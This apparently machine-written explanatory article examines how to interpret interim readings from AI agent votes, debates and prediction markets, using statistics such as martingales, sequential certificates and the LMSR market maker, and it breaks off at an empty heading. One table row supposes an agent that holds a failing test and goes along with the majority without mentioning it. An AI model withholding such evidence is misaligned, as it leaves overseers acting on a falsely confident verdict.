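# What an aggregate judgment from interacting AI agents means before it settles

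## What is being read, and what it means for it to settle

An *aggregate judgment* is a single answer or probability made by combining the outputs of several AI systems that answer the same question, or of one system that answers it many times. Votes, markets and discussion panels all produce one, and all of them show a figure well before they finish. The figure at a given moment is the *reading*. The *overseer* is the person or system that interprets the reading and decides whether to act on it. Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied how fully a market price combines what the traders separately know. Comparable experiments with language models are much more recent.

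Suppose a company wants to know whether a change to its software is safe to release. So that someone can check the answer later, the company defines "safe" as meaning that nobody has to withdraw the change within thirty days. It puts the question to a group of AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as reading files, running tests and placing trades. A few minutes later, the overseer's screen shows 62%. At least three quite different processes could have produced that number.

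### Three ways to arrive at 62%

The simplest way to get an aggregate judgment is to ask a model the same question many times and take a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) call this majority voting in *Debate or Vote*: each agent answers without seeing the others' answers, and a counting rule returns the most frequent one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on the next. If 50 of 100 planned runs have finished and 31 of them answered "safe", the screen shows 62%. The overseer can take a reading after every answer. The reading is the share of runs that answered "safe", and it may not match the probability of safety that any single run would give. All 50 runs could have been nearly certain of their answers, even though 31 answered "safe" and 19 "unsafe".

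In a prediction market, agents bet by trading contracts. In the common form described in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. Traders read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62% because, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has an incentive to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has an incentive to push the price down.

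Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, built such a market for three language-model agents. The market maker is a program that is always ready to trade at a price set by a formula, and it opens at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent receives the rules, the history of trades, its own holdings and the effect that trades of various sizes would have on the price. It then buys, sells or holds, and the program adjusts the price. The rules and the trades are *public information*, open to everyone. Each agent also has *private information*, something it knows and at least one other agent does not. An agent that wants only to maximise its expected profit on the current turn will trade until the price equals its own probability. So if the first of two such agents moves the price from 50 to 70 cents and the second moves it back to 62, the reading after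 both trades is the second agent's probability, not an average of the two agents' probabilities.

Under other market rules, the same 62 cents means something different. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents trade in random order for three rounds. Each agent sees the current price and bets only if its confidence in the outcome it predicts exceeds that outcome's price. The larger the gap, the larger the share of its wealth it stakes, so agents with more money move the price further.

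The third process is multi-agent debate, a discussion in rounds. Every agent first answers alone, and these answers form the *independent baseline*. In each later round, every agent receives the question again with its peers' answers from the previous round, and all agents revise at the same time. Choi and colleagues try arrangements in which all agents see all answers, each agent sees only some, or a central agent collects the answers and writes the revised one. The debate ends with a vote, but a program can compute a tally or an average after any round.

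Suppose five agents put the probability of "safe" at 50%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75% after the second round. Their average is 62%, but a tally would show 80%, since four lean towards "safe" and one leans neither way. "The second round" is also ambiguous, because Choi and colleagues number the independent answers as round zero, while Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, number them as round one. By the end of round two, the agents have read one another's answers twice under the first numbering and once under the second.

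Companies were running systems similar to all three in 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every code change at Anthropic, an AI developer. The agents look for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs, and a human decides whether to approve the change. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a mode that sends one question to agents running GPT and Claude models at the same time and summarises where their reports agree and differ. In an xAI product, several agents cross-reference their findings and refine them as intermediate results come in. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that customers of the investing app Public can have AI agents trade event contracts on Kalshi, a large prediction market, under rules the customer has approved.

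### Four things the figure could estimate

The overseer wants the 62% to be informative about something, and there are four candidates.

The agents' *present opinions* are their current beliefs, where "belief" means only the probability an agent states or acts on. The *limit value* is the reading the process would reach if it kept running, and the *convergence error* is the gap between that value and the present reading. The *pooled-information estimate* is the probability a flawless reasoner would assign given everything the agents collectively know. The truth is 100% if the change is safe and 0% if it isn't.

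Any two of these can differ:

| Pair | A case in which they come apart |
|---|---|
| Present opinions, limit value | The agents average 62%, but one has just posted a failing test that the others will read next round, and the average will end near 20%. |
| Present opinions, pooled information | One agent knows that the change removes a file lock, another that two programs write to that file. Each alone thinks the change harmless; together the facts imply corrupted data. |
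| Present opinions, truth | Every agent says 95%, and the company withdraws the change the next day. |
| Limit value, pooled information | The agent with the failing test gives in to the majority without mentioning it, and the discussion ends at 90%. |
| Limit value, truth | A model that answers "safe" on 62% of its runs will still show about 62% after a million runs, whether or not the change is safe. |
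| Pooled information, truth | Everything the agents know supports 97%, and a fault in a library that none of them has read takes the service down. |

The reading can also fail to reflect the agents' current opinions. Under the betting rule in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, an agent that predicts "safe" with 55% confidence places no bet while "safe" costs 62 cents. If all ten agents are in that position, the price stays at 62 cents even though none of them is 62% confident.

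Experimenters can close some of these gaps by design. Galanis gives the three agents facts that jointly determine the answer, so the pooled-information estimate equals the truth in every market. This makes failures easy to score, but a company deciding on a release can't be sure that its pooled information determines the answer. Theorists also use the *outsider's estimate* as a formal benchmark, which is the probability that a rational observer would assign after seeing only the public record.

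### Settled, paused, agreed, cut off

A process has *settled* when its reading would not change if the process continued under the same rules. A new test result or a sixth agent may well shift a settled discussion, but that does not show that the earlier verdict was premature under the original rules. For a running tally, the definition also needs a margin for change, because a 51st answer must move 31 of 50 (62%) to either 62.7% or 60.8%.

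A reading that has stopped moving may only have paused. One of Galanis's designs shows how this can happen in the benchmark case, where every agent trades until the price matches its own probability and all the agents know this. A contract pays only if exactly two of three facts, A, B and C, are true. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and each agent sees two of them. All three are in fact true, so the contract is worthless.

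Agent 1 sees that B and C are true. The contract then pays if A is false, which is an even chance, so the price goes to 0.50. Everyone can now infer that B and C are not both false, since agent 1 would then have sent the price to zero. Agent 2 sees that A and C are true, which also gives an even chance, and leaves the price at 0.50. If C had been false, agent 2 would have known that B was true, and so whether the contract pays, and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. Everyone can therefore infer from the unchanged price that C is true. Agent 3, who sees A and B, now knows that all three are true and sends the price from 0.50 to zero. The public information grew between the first trade and the second, even though the reading did not move.

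Agents can agree before their debate has settled. Five agents can all say "safe" in round two, then split in round three after reading reasons they had not yet seen. A debate can also settle in disagreement, with three agents repeating one answer and two repeating another for as long as the debate runs.

A process can also stop because its budget has run out. Galanis ends the markets after three, six or nine turns, and Choi and colleagues end their debates after two, three or five rounds, all chosen in advance. The last reading becomes the official answer, even if it would have changed had the process continued. Two other designs by Galanis show how much this can hide. In both, the contract pays only if all three facts are true, and each agent sees one fact. If the first two facts are true, the benchmark price goes to 0.25 and then to 0.50, and the third agent's fact takes it to 1 or to 0.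 A market stopped after two trades would therefore give a reading of 50% whether the third fact was true or false.

### Updating, odds and calibration

*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising a probability on new evidence. The new probability is the share of cases fitting the evidence in which the claim is true. Suppose that 62 of 100 comparable software changes were safe, and that a trial on a few machines passed for 56 of the safe changes and 14 of the 38 unsafe ones. If the new change passes the trial, the probability that it is safe is 56 out of 70, or 80%. If it fails, the probability is 6 out of 30, or 20%.

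The same step is often quicker in *odds*, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. The rule becomes

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

A probability of 62% is odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.63. A pass is about 2.45 times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones, so the odds after a pass are 1.63 × 2.45, or about 4 to 1, which is 80% again. Odds make pooling easy. If the agents' pieces of evidence are independent given the true state, each piece multiplies the odds by one factor.

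A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it assigns probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases. The figures above are calibrated, since 56 of the 70 changes rated at 80% were safe. Only a long record can confirm or refute calibration, so one failed release rated at 62% does not refute it. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. If 62 in 100 of a company's changes are safe, a program that assigns 62% to every change is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one change from another.

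### Why a rational forecast should not drift

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. One example, from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), is the belief that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The belief starts at 25%. The first toss moves it to 50% or 0% with equal chance, and the mean of those is 25%. If the first toss is heads, the second moves the belief from 50% to 100% or 0% with equal chance, and the mean is 50%. If the first toss is tails, the belief stays at 0% after the second.

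The software trial behaves in the same way: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%. The trial sorts the 62 safe changes into a group of 56 and a group of 6, and sorting neither adds a safe change nor removes one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general law, that the expected probability after seeing the evidence must equal the probability before. In symbols, for a hypothesis *H* and possible observations *e*,

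$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H, e) = P(H).$$

So a foreseeable change in a forecast signals a mistake. If agents at 62% can already predict that tomorrow's forecast will average 70%, then either their current evidence supports 70% and today's forecast is wrong, or tomorrow's forecast will be wrong. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It fits a line across many questions to predict the change in a model's belief from its starting belief. The expected slope is zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

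The law requires the mean change in a rational agent's estimate to be zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) states this too strongly when it says that such an agent should be unable to predict the direction of its next update. Before the software trial, the estimate has a 70% chance of rising by 18 points and a 30% chance of falling by 42. A rise is more likely, but the expected change is still zero because 0.70 × 18 equals 0.30 × 42.

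The mean also depends on what the forecaster knows. An overseer who has watched the trial fail can foresee the drop to 20%, even though no agent has made an error. Hindsight has a similar effect. Among the 62 changes that were safe, the average forecast rises from 62% to about 74% after the trial, so a file of successful releases will contain many forecasts that rose.

The absence of drift also does not prove that the agents are reasoning. Suppose an urn holds 62 white balls and 38 black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The expected share of white stays at 62% forever, though no reasoning is involved. This is Pólya's urn, and Choi and colleagues note that their mathematical model of debate is closely related to it. The share approaches a limit in any one run, as a martingale confined between 0 and 1 must, but the limit differs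 from run to run. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) relies on the same guarantee for the beliefs implied by a language model's successive answers, and treats the limit as an uncertain quantity with its own probability distribution. A process without the martingale property may have no limit. For example, agents who each switch to whatever was the minority view last round can swing back and forth indefinitely. When a martingale stands at 62%, that figure is only the mean of a spread of possible end points.

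## A vote tally read before sampling ends

Repeated voting is the easiest to interpret of the three processes that could have put 62% on the overseer's screen, because no run sees another run's answer. Wang and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2022 as *self-consistency*, in which only the final answer of each chain of reasoning counts as a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the early result that made it popular. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

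Each run is a draw from the fixed distribution of answers this model gives to this question at these settings. The limit value is the share of "safe" answers in that distribution, and the convergence error is ordinary sampling error, which the overseer can compute. This holds only for finished runs. An answer taken partway through a run can be much less accurate. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), the first answer to stay the same over three confident probes was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% at completion.

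Counting votes requires first deciding which answers are the same. Suppose a model answers "42" on 30% of runs, "42.0" on 25% and "43" on 45%. A program that compares strings returns 43, but one that compares numbers merges the first two answers and returns 42. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that merging equivalent answers can make a correct answer win when it would otherwise lose.

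### How far off an early tally can be

Take a model that answers "safe" on 60% of runs and "unsafe" on the rest. After five runs, the majority points the wrong way if at most two of them said "safe":

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.32.$$

The same sum gives a 0.15 chance of a wrong tally after 25 runs and about 0.02 after 101. "Wrong" means only that the tally disagrees with the model's long-run majority.

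The reliability of an early tally depends on the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives an upper bound of $(k-1)e^{-n\delta^2/2}$ on the probability that the leading answer after *n* samples is not the most common one overall, where *k* is the number of possible answers and δ is the gap. Under this bound, halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for the same error. The bound overstates how many samples are needed. When two answers split 60 to 40, it gives 150 samples for a 5% error, while the exact sum gives about 67.

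On any one question, the error falls exponentially as more samples are drawn, but a benchmark includes some questions on which the model is almost evenly split, and errors on these persist long after they have stopped on the others. That would explain why *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* finds that error over whole datasets falls more slowly, as a power law, and why it recommends allocating more of a limited budget to difficult questions.

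The overseer's tally is 31 "safe" out of 50. Its standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so the usual 95% range for the model's true share runs from about 49% to 75%, which just includes an even split. The tally is a much better guide to a narrower question the overseer may be asking, which is whether "safe" will have the majority when all 100 planned runs are in. "Safe" needs only 20 of the remaining 50 votes, and even an evenly split model would supply at least 20 of them 94% of the time.

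Once "safe" has 51 votes, the remaining runs cannot change the verdict, and the company can cancel them. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) calls this "exact curtailment". For example, if a verdict requires 28 votes from a pool of 32, sampling can stop once an answer has 28. Curtailment saves money, but the verdict is just as likely to be wrong as it would be after the full poll.

### Why repeated looking spoils a significance test

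An overseer who watches the tally will be tempted to stop as soon as the lead looks convincing. The usual test is to assume that the model is evenly split, compute the probability that it would then produce a lead at least this large, and accept the leader if that probability is below 5%. Five votes out of five (3.1%), seven or more out of eight (3.5%), and nine or more out of eleven (3.3%) all pass.

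Each of these tests is sound if it is the only one the overseer performs. But an overseer who checks the tally after 5, 8 and 11 votes, and stops as soon as one test passes, will accept "safe" from an evenly split model 6.3% of the time. An overseer willing to accept whichever answer is ahead will be wrong 12.6% of the time. With unlimited checks, the error rate goes to 100%, because an evenly split tally eventually strays far enough to pass any fixed significance level. The textbook inequalities don't directly help because, as *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) points out, they assume a fixed number of samples, and here the number depends on the votes.

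The classical remedy is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. After each new observation, it compares how likely the observations so far are under two hypotheses, and it stops when the ratio crosses a boundary. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, applied the test to voting and found that it worked well but lost its guarantee, because their program estimates the two hypotheses from the same answers it is testing and restarts whenever the lead changes. They also blame checking after every answer, but this seems wrong, since Wald's test allows such checking as long as the hypotheses are fixed beforehand.

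### A certificate built from bets

An *anytime-valid* guarantee holds however often the overseer looks and whenever the overseer stops. The usual way to get one is to imagine a bettor who tries to make money from the votes. Suppose the overseer decides, before the first vote, to test the hypothesis that the model answers "safe" at most half the time. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on "safe" at even odds before each vote. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to profit, so the bettor becoming rich is evidence against it.

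A bettor who starts with $1 and stakes everything on "safe" each time has $32 after five straight "safe" votes, but a single "unsafe" leaves nothing to bet with. A bettor who stakes half each time multiplies the money by 1.5 after a "safe" and by 0.5 after an "unsafe", and so has $17.09 after seven straight "safe" votes and $25.63 after eight.

If the model is evenly split, the half-staking bettor's expected factor is the mean of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1, so the wealth is a martingale. If "safe" has less than half, the expected wealth shrinks. A sequence whose expected next value is at most its present value is a *supermartingale*, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for one that starts at 1 and never goes negative,

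$$P\left(\sup_{n} W_n \ge u\right) \le \frac{1}{u}.$$

This is because a bettor who stops on reaching *u* dollars still has expected wealth of at most $1. That expected wealth is also at least *u* times the chance of reaching *u* dollars, so the chance can't exceed 1/*u*. With *u* = 20, a bet on an answer that lacks a majority has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The bound covers the highest point of the whole path, so checking the tally more often doesn't raise this limit. Five votes are enough for the reckless bettor to reach $20, and eight are enough for the cautious one.

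The overseer's 31 to 19 is nowhere near. Staking half leaves 55 cents. Even the best constant stake, chosen with hindsight at 24% of the money, turns $1 into only $4.28. If the true share is θ, the best stake is 2θ − 1 of current wealth, and Singh and Chowdhury show that a certificate at error level α then takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\theta\ln(2\theta)+(1-\theta)\ln\big(2(1-\theta)\big)}$$

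samples. At the 5% level this comes to 8 for a share of 90%, 103 for a share of 62% and 149 for a share of 60%. A lopsided question settles in a handful of votes, and a close one can exhaust any reasonable budget.

### Seven votes, or fifty-three

In practice, nobody names the answer in advance, the list of possible answers is often open-ended, and the most common answer may have well under half the votes. Published certificates require very different numbers of votes, mostly because they handle these complications differently.

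Before each new vote, the Martingale Majority Certificate of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan places two bets on the leading answer, one against the runner-up and one against all the remaining answers combined. It stops sampling when both bets have grown twentyfold. Instead of choosing one stake, it can divide the initial dollar evenly among bettors who each assume a different share for the leader, from 50% to 100%. After *s* unanimous votes for an established leader, their combined wealth is $(2^{s+1}-1)/(s+1)$, which passes 20 at the seventh vote. The proof assumes that samples are independent, and its null hypothesis is that no round's leader is truly ahead. That hypothesis doesn't cover a run in which the lead passes from an answer that is truly ahead to one that isn't.

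Singh and Chowdhury avoid the problem by giving each answer its own bettor, who starts after the answer first appears. They divide the error allowance in advance, with half for the first answer to appear, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third, and so on, so the shares never exceed the whole allowance however many answers appear. The first answer's bettor must therefore reach $40 instead of $20. At half stakes, that takes eleven unanimous votes, one to introduce the answer and ten to reach $40. A *reward model*, a second model that scores responses, adjusts the stakes. Bad scores delay the certificate but don't invalidate it, because the program places each bet before it sees the vote.

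Requiring an answer to have a larger share than all others combined can be too strict. Suppose the most common answer has 30%, the runner-up has 10%, and sixty others have 1% each. The most common answer fails this test because the other answers total 70%. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, drop that requirement and test only whether an answer chosen in advance is more common than every other single answer. An even more common answer might still exist but not have come up yet. An answer with share *u* has probability $(1-u)^t$ of not appearing in *t* samples. From this they derive a ceiling on the share of any unseen answer, which at the 5% level is about 35% after 12 samples and 12% after 50. The certificate requires the chosen answer's share to be demonstrably above this ceiling.

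On one simulated distribution designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the most common answer within 512 samples in 93% of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. The two methods differ little when answers are concentrated. On emergency-room cases given to Qwen3-30B, CITE stopped after about 12 samples on average. CITE's guarantee holds only if the answer to be certified is chosen before sampling, and Ota and colleagues leave open whether their efficiency result would still hold if the program instead picked whichever answer was leading.

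Mouzouni, in a paper dated February 2026 and revised that November, gives a certified rule that cannot stop before 53 unanimous votes at the 5% level. The rule draws a margin of error around all the answer frequencies at once, rather than betting, and stops when the lead exceeds three times that margin. It works for any number of possible answers. To allow for repeated looks, it divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes, which leaves less than 2 in 100,000 for the look at 53 votes. With a budget of 20 samples it can never stop early, and the paper concludes that certified stopping saves nothing at the budgets people use. That conclusion holds for this rule, but Singh and Chowdhury's can certify an outright majority, which is a stronger claim, after eleven unanimous votes. Their rule also works when the list of answers is open and the leader isn't named in advance, so the 53-vote minimum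 comes more from Mouzouni's method of proof than from the problem itself.

In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) add the option of refusing to answer. Given a fixed budget, their program can otherwise stop early or vote with all the answers it has. The proven version requires a known upper limit on the number of distinct answers. Even with two possible answers, its margin of error stays above 100 percentage points until the 62nd unanimous vote. Their experiments had pools of 16 answers per question and used a version without a proof. On GSM8K, that version drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and declined to answer 18.8% of the questions.

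Their simulations also show that ad hoc stopping rules can stop too early. If the first few votes agree, the estimated variance is zero, so a margin of error computed from it is also zero. In about a third of runs, a rule that could stop after two votes on this basis certified a lead that did not meet its threshold. With the correction term that the proof calls for, this happened in none of 200,000 runs.

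| Rule, at the 5% level | What it certifies | Votes needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything on an answer named in advance | The answer has more than half | 5 |
| Stake half on an answer named in advance | The answer has more than half | 8 |
| Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, even spread of bettors | The leader beats the runner-up, and the rest combined | 7, once there is a leader |
| Singh and Chowdhury, half stakes | Some answer has more than half | 11 |
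| Ota and colleagues | An answer named in advance is the commonest | About 12 on average in the emergency-room test |
| Mouzouni | The leader is the commonest answer | 53 |
| Liu and colleagues, proven version, two answers | The lead exceeds a chosen threshold | At least 62 |

How many samples a certificate saves depends on the questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan allowed up to 100 samples per problem at a 10% error level. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 75 on average and got 62.2% of the problems right, the same accuracy as with all 100.

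### The commonest answer and the correct one

All these guarantees concern the answer the model gives most often. If the earlier model answers "safe" on 60% of runs but the change is unsafe, a single run is right 40% of the time, a majority of 5 runs 32%, a majority of 25 about 15%, and a majority of 101 about 2%. More sampling therefore reduces the convergence error while making the aggregate judgment more likely to be wrong. The certificate takes no longer to obtain than it would if "safe" were correct, and Liu and colleagues say of their own rule that the analysis cannot distinguish the two cases.

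Self-consistency becomes steadily more accurate with more samples, a property listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but only on questions where the correct answer is the most common one. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of runs will still win the vote if the errors are scattered across many different answers. But if the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, voting amplifies the error. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

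The overseer can't tell from votes alone which kind of question they have. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for using questions with known answers, because voting removes random variation but not systematic bias. Mouzouni asks the model many such questions, about ten times each, and counts how often the most common answer is acceptable. The result was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The company with the software change could do the same with past changes whose outcomes it knows. It would learn how far to trust a majority on changes of that kind, but not whether this one is an exception.

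The size of the lead carries some information about truth, but this is an empirical finding, not a theorem. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found narrower leads on the MATH-500 problems that humans had rated harder. In Singh and Chowdhury's experiments, 94.5% of the answers certified early were correct, compared with 88.9% for the Martingale Majority Certificate. The error level limits a different kind of mistake, so the 5.5% and 11.1% of answers that were wrong don't contradict it.

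Training for agreement can also weaken the link between agreement and accuracy. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to give more concentrated answers, without showing it any correct ones. The average number of samples before stopping fell from 86.5 to 61.2, and accuracy rose from 36.8% to 81.0%. But the training signal rewards a wide lead for any answer, right or wrong, so when the model's most common answer is false, the same training would cause that answer to be certified after fewer samples.

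### Samples that are not independent

Fifty votes carry the weight of fifty only if they are independent. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of *n* votes is as variable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0.1, 50 votes count as about 8.5, and the standard error of an evenly split tally grows from 7 percentage points to 17. However many votes the company buys, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 10.

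Separate calls to an unchanged model, with the same question and no shared memory, are nearly independent. Mouzouni lists ways they can become dependent, such as the provider updating the model partway through or processing requests in batches that affect one another. The dependence is more serious when agents see other votes before casting their own, and a single constant ρ does not describe it. Runs that branch from a common beginning to save computation are also dependent, though less obviously.

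Suppose an agent drafts one plan for reviewing the change, and 50 runs continue from it. Half of the plans the agent might have drafted lead to "safe" in 66% of continuations, and the other half in 34%. Over all plans, the agent is evenly split, and the verdicts from two continuations of the same plan have a correlation of about 0.1. If the tally is 31 to 19 for "safe", this plan is almost certainly of the first kind. Another thousand continuations would confirm this but add no information about the verdicts other plans would have produced.

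Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, separate the two claims. The *realized* claim is that "safe" has a majority given the plan actually drawn, and the *population* claim is that it has a majority on average over all the plans that could have been drawn. They prove that a betting certificate remains valid for the realized claim even when ρ is unknown. Its error for the population claim can far exceed the nominal level, because the bettor gradually learns which plan was drawn and profits from that knowledge.

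The same distinction applies to a whole class of questions as well as to a single one, and they measured it for a class. They gave the model Claude Haiku 4.5 150 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, thirty times each. For each problem, they used ten answers to select a leader and the other twenty to test it. The leader got only about 42% of the test votes on average, so the claim about the whole class looked false. Yet the certificate fired on 24% of the problems.

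Those certificates were correct about the individual problems, since the leader did have a majority of the test votes on each one. But even together, they don't prove that the model answers AIME problems consistently. On GSM8K, the leader averaged 98% of the test votes, so the distinction made no practical difference. Each AIME answer had a tight limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so the AIME figures illustrate the statistics better than they measure what current models can do.

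The correlation across problems was 0.48 on AIME and 0.435 on GSM8K, so for judging the model in general, many answers to one problem are worth only about two answers to different problems. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe therefore place one bet per problem instead of one per answer. With this method, the certificate did not fire in any of their resampled AIME data. If the number of answers is the only constraint, asking each problem once and covering as many problems as possible gives the most information about the model in general. An overseer who must decide about one software change should instead use all the runs on that change, starting each one afresh.

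## A market price read while trading continues

Traders in a market respond to one another, unlike the separate runs in a vote. A price of 62 cents depends on what the agents believe, but also on how much they are willing to bet, who traded last, and the rule that turns trades into prices.

### How an automated market maker sets the price

In a market with few traders, a buyer may wait a long time for a seller. An *automated market maker*, such as the program in Galanis's experiments, removes the wait. Most such programs use the *logarithmic market scoring rule* (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. Suppose one contract pays $1 if the software change is safe and another pays $1 if it is unsafe, and the program has sold $q_s$ shares of the first and $q_u$ of the second. It keeps track of a *cost function*,

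$$C(q_s,q_u) = b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_s/b}+e^{q_u/b}\right),$$

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price on the screen is the cost per share of a very small purchase of "safe". Its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, take a simple form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q_s-q_u}{b}.$$

The price opens at 50 cents, and every *b* shares of "safe" that traders buy raise the price's log-odds by 1, where *b* is the *liquidity parameter*. With *b* = 100, moving the price from 50 to 62 cents takes 49 shares and costs $27.44. With *b* = 10, it takes 4.9 shares and costs $2.74. So in a market with low liquidity, a reading of 62% may reflect a single bet of less than three dollars.

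Raising *b* makes the price harder to move, but it can cost the company more. If the program opens at 50 cents, it can lose up to *b* ln 2, which is $69.31 for *b* = 100 and $6.93 for *b* = 10. *b* also affects how quickly the price settles and at what level.

### Three parts of the error

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, split the error of a price after *t* trades into three parts:

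$$p^{\text{true}}-p_t=\underbrace{(p^{\text{true}}-\bar p)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(\bar p-p^{*})}_{\text{market-maker bias}}+\underbrace{(p^{*}-p_t)}_{\text{convergence error}}.$$

$p^{\text{true}}$ is the event's true probability, not its outcome, so it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The *market-clearing price* $\bar p$ is the price at which the traders would stop trading if they traded only among themselves, with a seller for every buyer. The limit value $p^{*}$ is the price at which they stop when they trade with the market maker.

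Sampling error arises because a market has a limited number of traders, each with a noisy estimate of the truth. If their errors are independent, sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of traders. Dudík and colleagues do not address correlated errors, although copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

Market-maker bias arises because the program always takes the other side of a trade. It ends up with a position that the traders would otherwise have to hold among themselves, which keeps the price closer to where it opened. For small *b*, this bias is proportional to *b*. Convergence error shrinks as $\gamma^t$ over *t* trades, where γ is 1 minus a term proportional to *b*. A larger *b* therefore makes the price settle faster, but at a more biased value.

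### Two traders, two levels of liquidity

A small example shows both effects. Agent 1 gives the change an 88% chance of being safe (log-odds of 2), and Agent 2 gives it 50% (log-odds of 0). They take turns trading, starting from a price of 0.5, and neither changes its belief on seeing the price. Both are risk-averse, with the *exponential utility* function $u(W)=-e^{-W}$ for wealth *W*, so each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, and their willingness to bet does not depend on how rich they are.

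An agent that already holds *r* shares of "safe" has less use for another dollar if the change turns out to be safe. With these preferences, it trades until

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P}{1-P}\,e^{-r},$$

where *P* is its own probability and *r* its holding after the trade. In log-odds, it stops at its own belief minus *r*.

When *b* = 1, buying *r* shares of "safe" gives the price log-odds of *r*, and agent 1 wants those log-odds to equal 2 − *r*. It therefore buys one share, which brings the price to 0.731, well below its own probability of 0.88. Agent 2 finds this price too high and buys half a share of "unsafe", which lowers the log-odds to 0.5 and the price to 0.622. Agent 1 then buys another quarter of a share of "safe", and so on.

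| | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Trade 4 | Limit value | Price without a market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.679 | 0.651 | 0.661 | 0.731 |
| *b* = 0.25 | 0.832 | 0.579 | 0.793 | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.731 |

The first price with *b* = 1 equals the price without a market maker only by coincidence. The price converges to 2/(2 + *b*) in log-odds. Each trade moves it past this limit to the other side and divides its distance from the limit by 1 + *b*, so the distance halves with every trade when *b* = 1 but shrinks by only a fifth when *b* = 0.25. The price with *b* = 1 therefore settles quickly, but 7 percentage points below the market-clearing price, while the price with *b* = 0.25 swings for much longer around a value only 2 points below it.

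Suppose the true probability is 80%. After four trades, the price with *b* = 1 is 15 points too low, with about 7 points from sampling error, 7 from market-maker bias and 1 from convergence error. The price with *b* = 0.25 is 17 points too low, with about 7 points from sampling error, 2 from market-maker bias and 8 from convergence error. The two prices are about equally wrong, but further trading would remove nearly half of the error at *b* = 0.25 and almost none of it at *b* = 1, where the price is steadier.

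The best choice of *b* therefore depends on how long the market will run. In the example, *b* = 1 gives a price closer to the market-clearing price during the first four trades, and *b* = 0.25 does so from the seventh trade on. Dudík and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten traders and five contracts. For their LMSR market, the theory implies that reducing the squared convergence error by a factor of ten takes about 115 trades at *b* = 0.1 and half as many at *b* = 0.2. They recommend setting *b* in proportion to the total amount the traders are prepared to stake.

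### When to average successive prices

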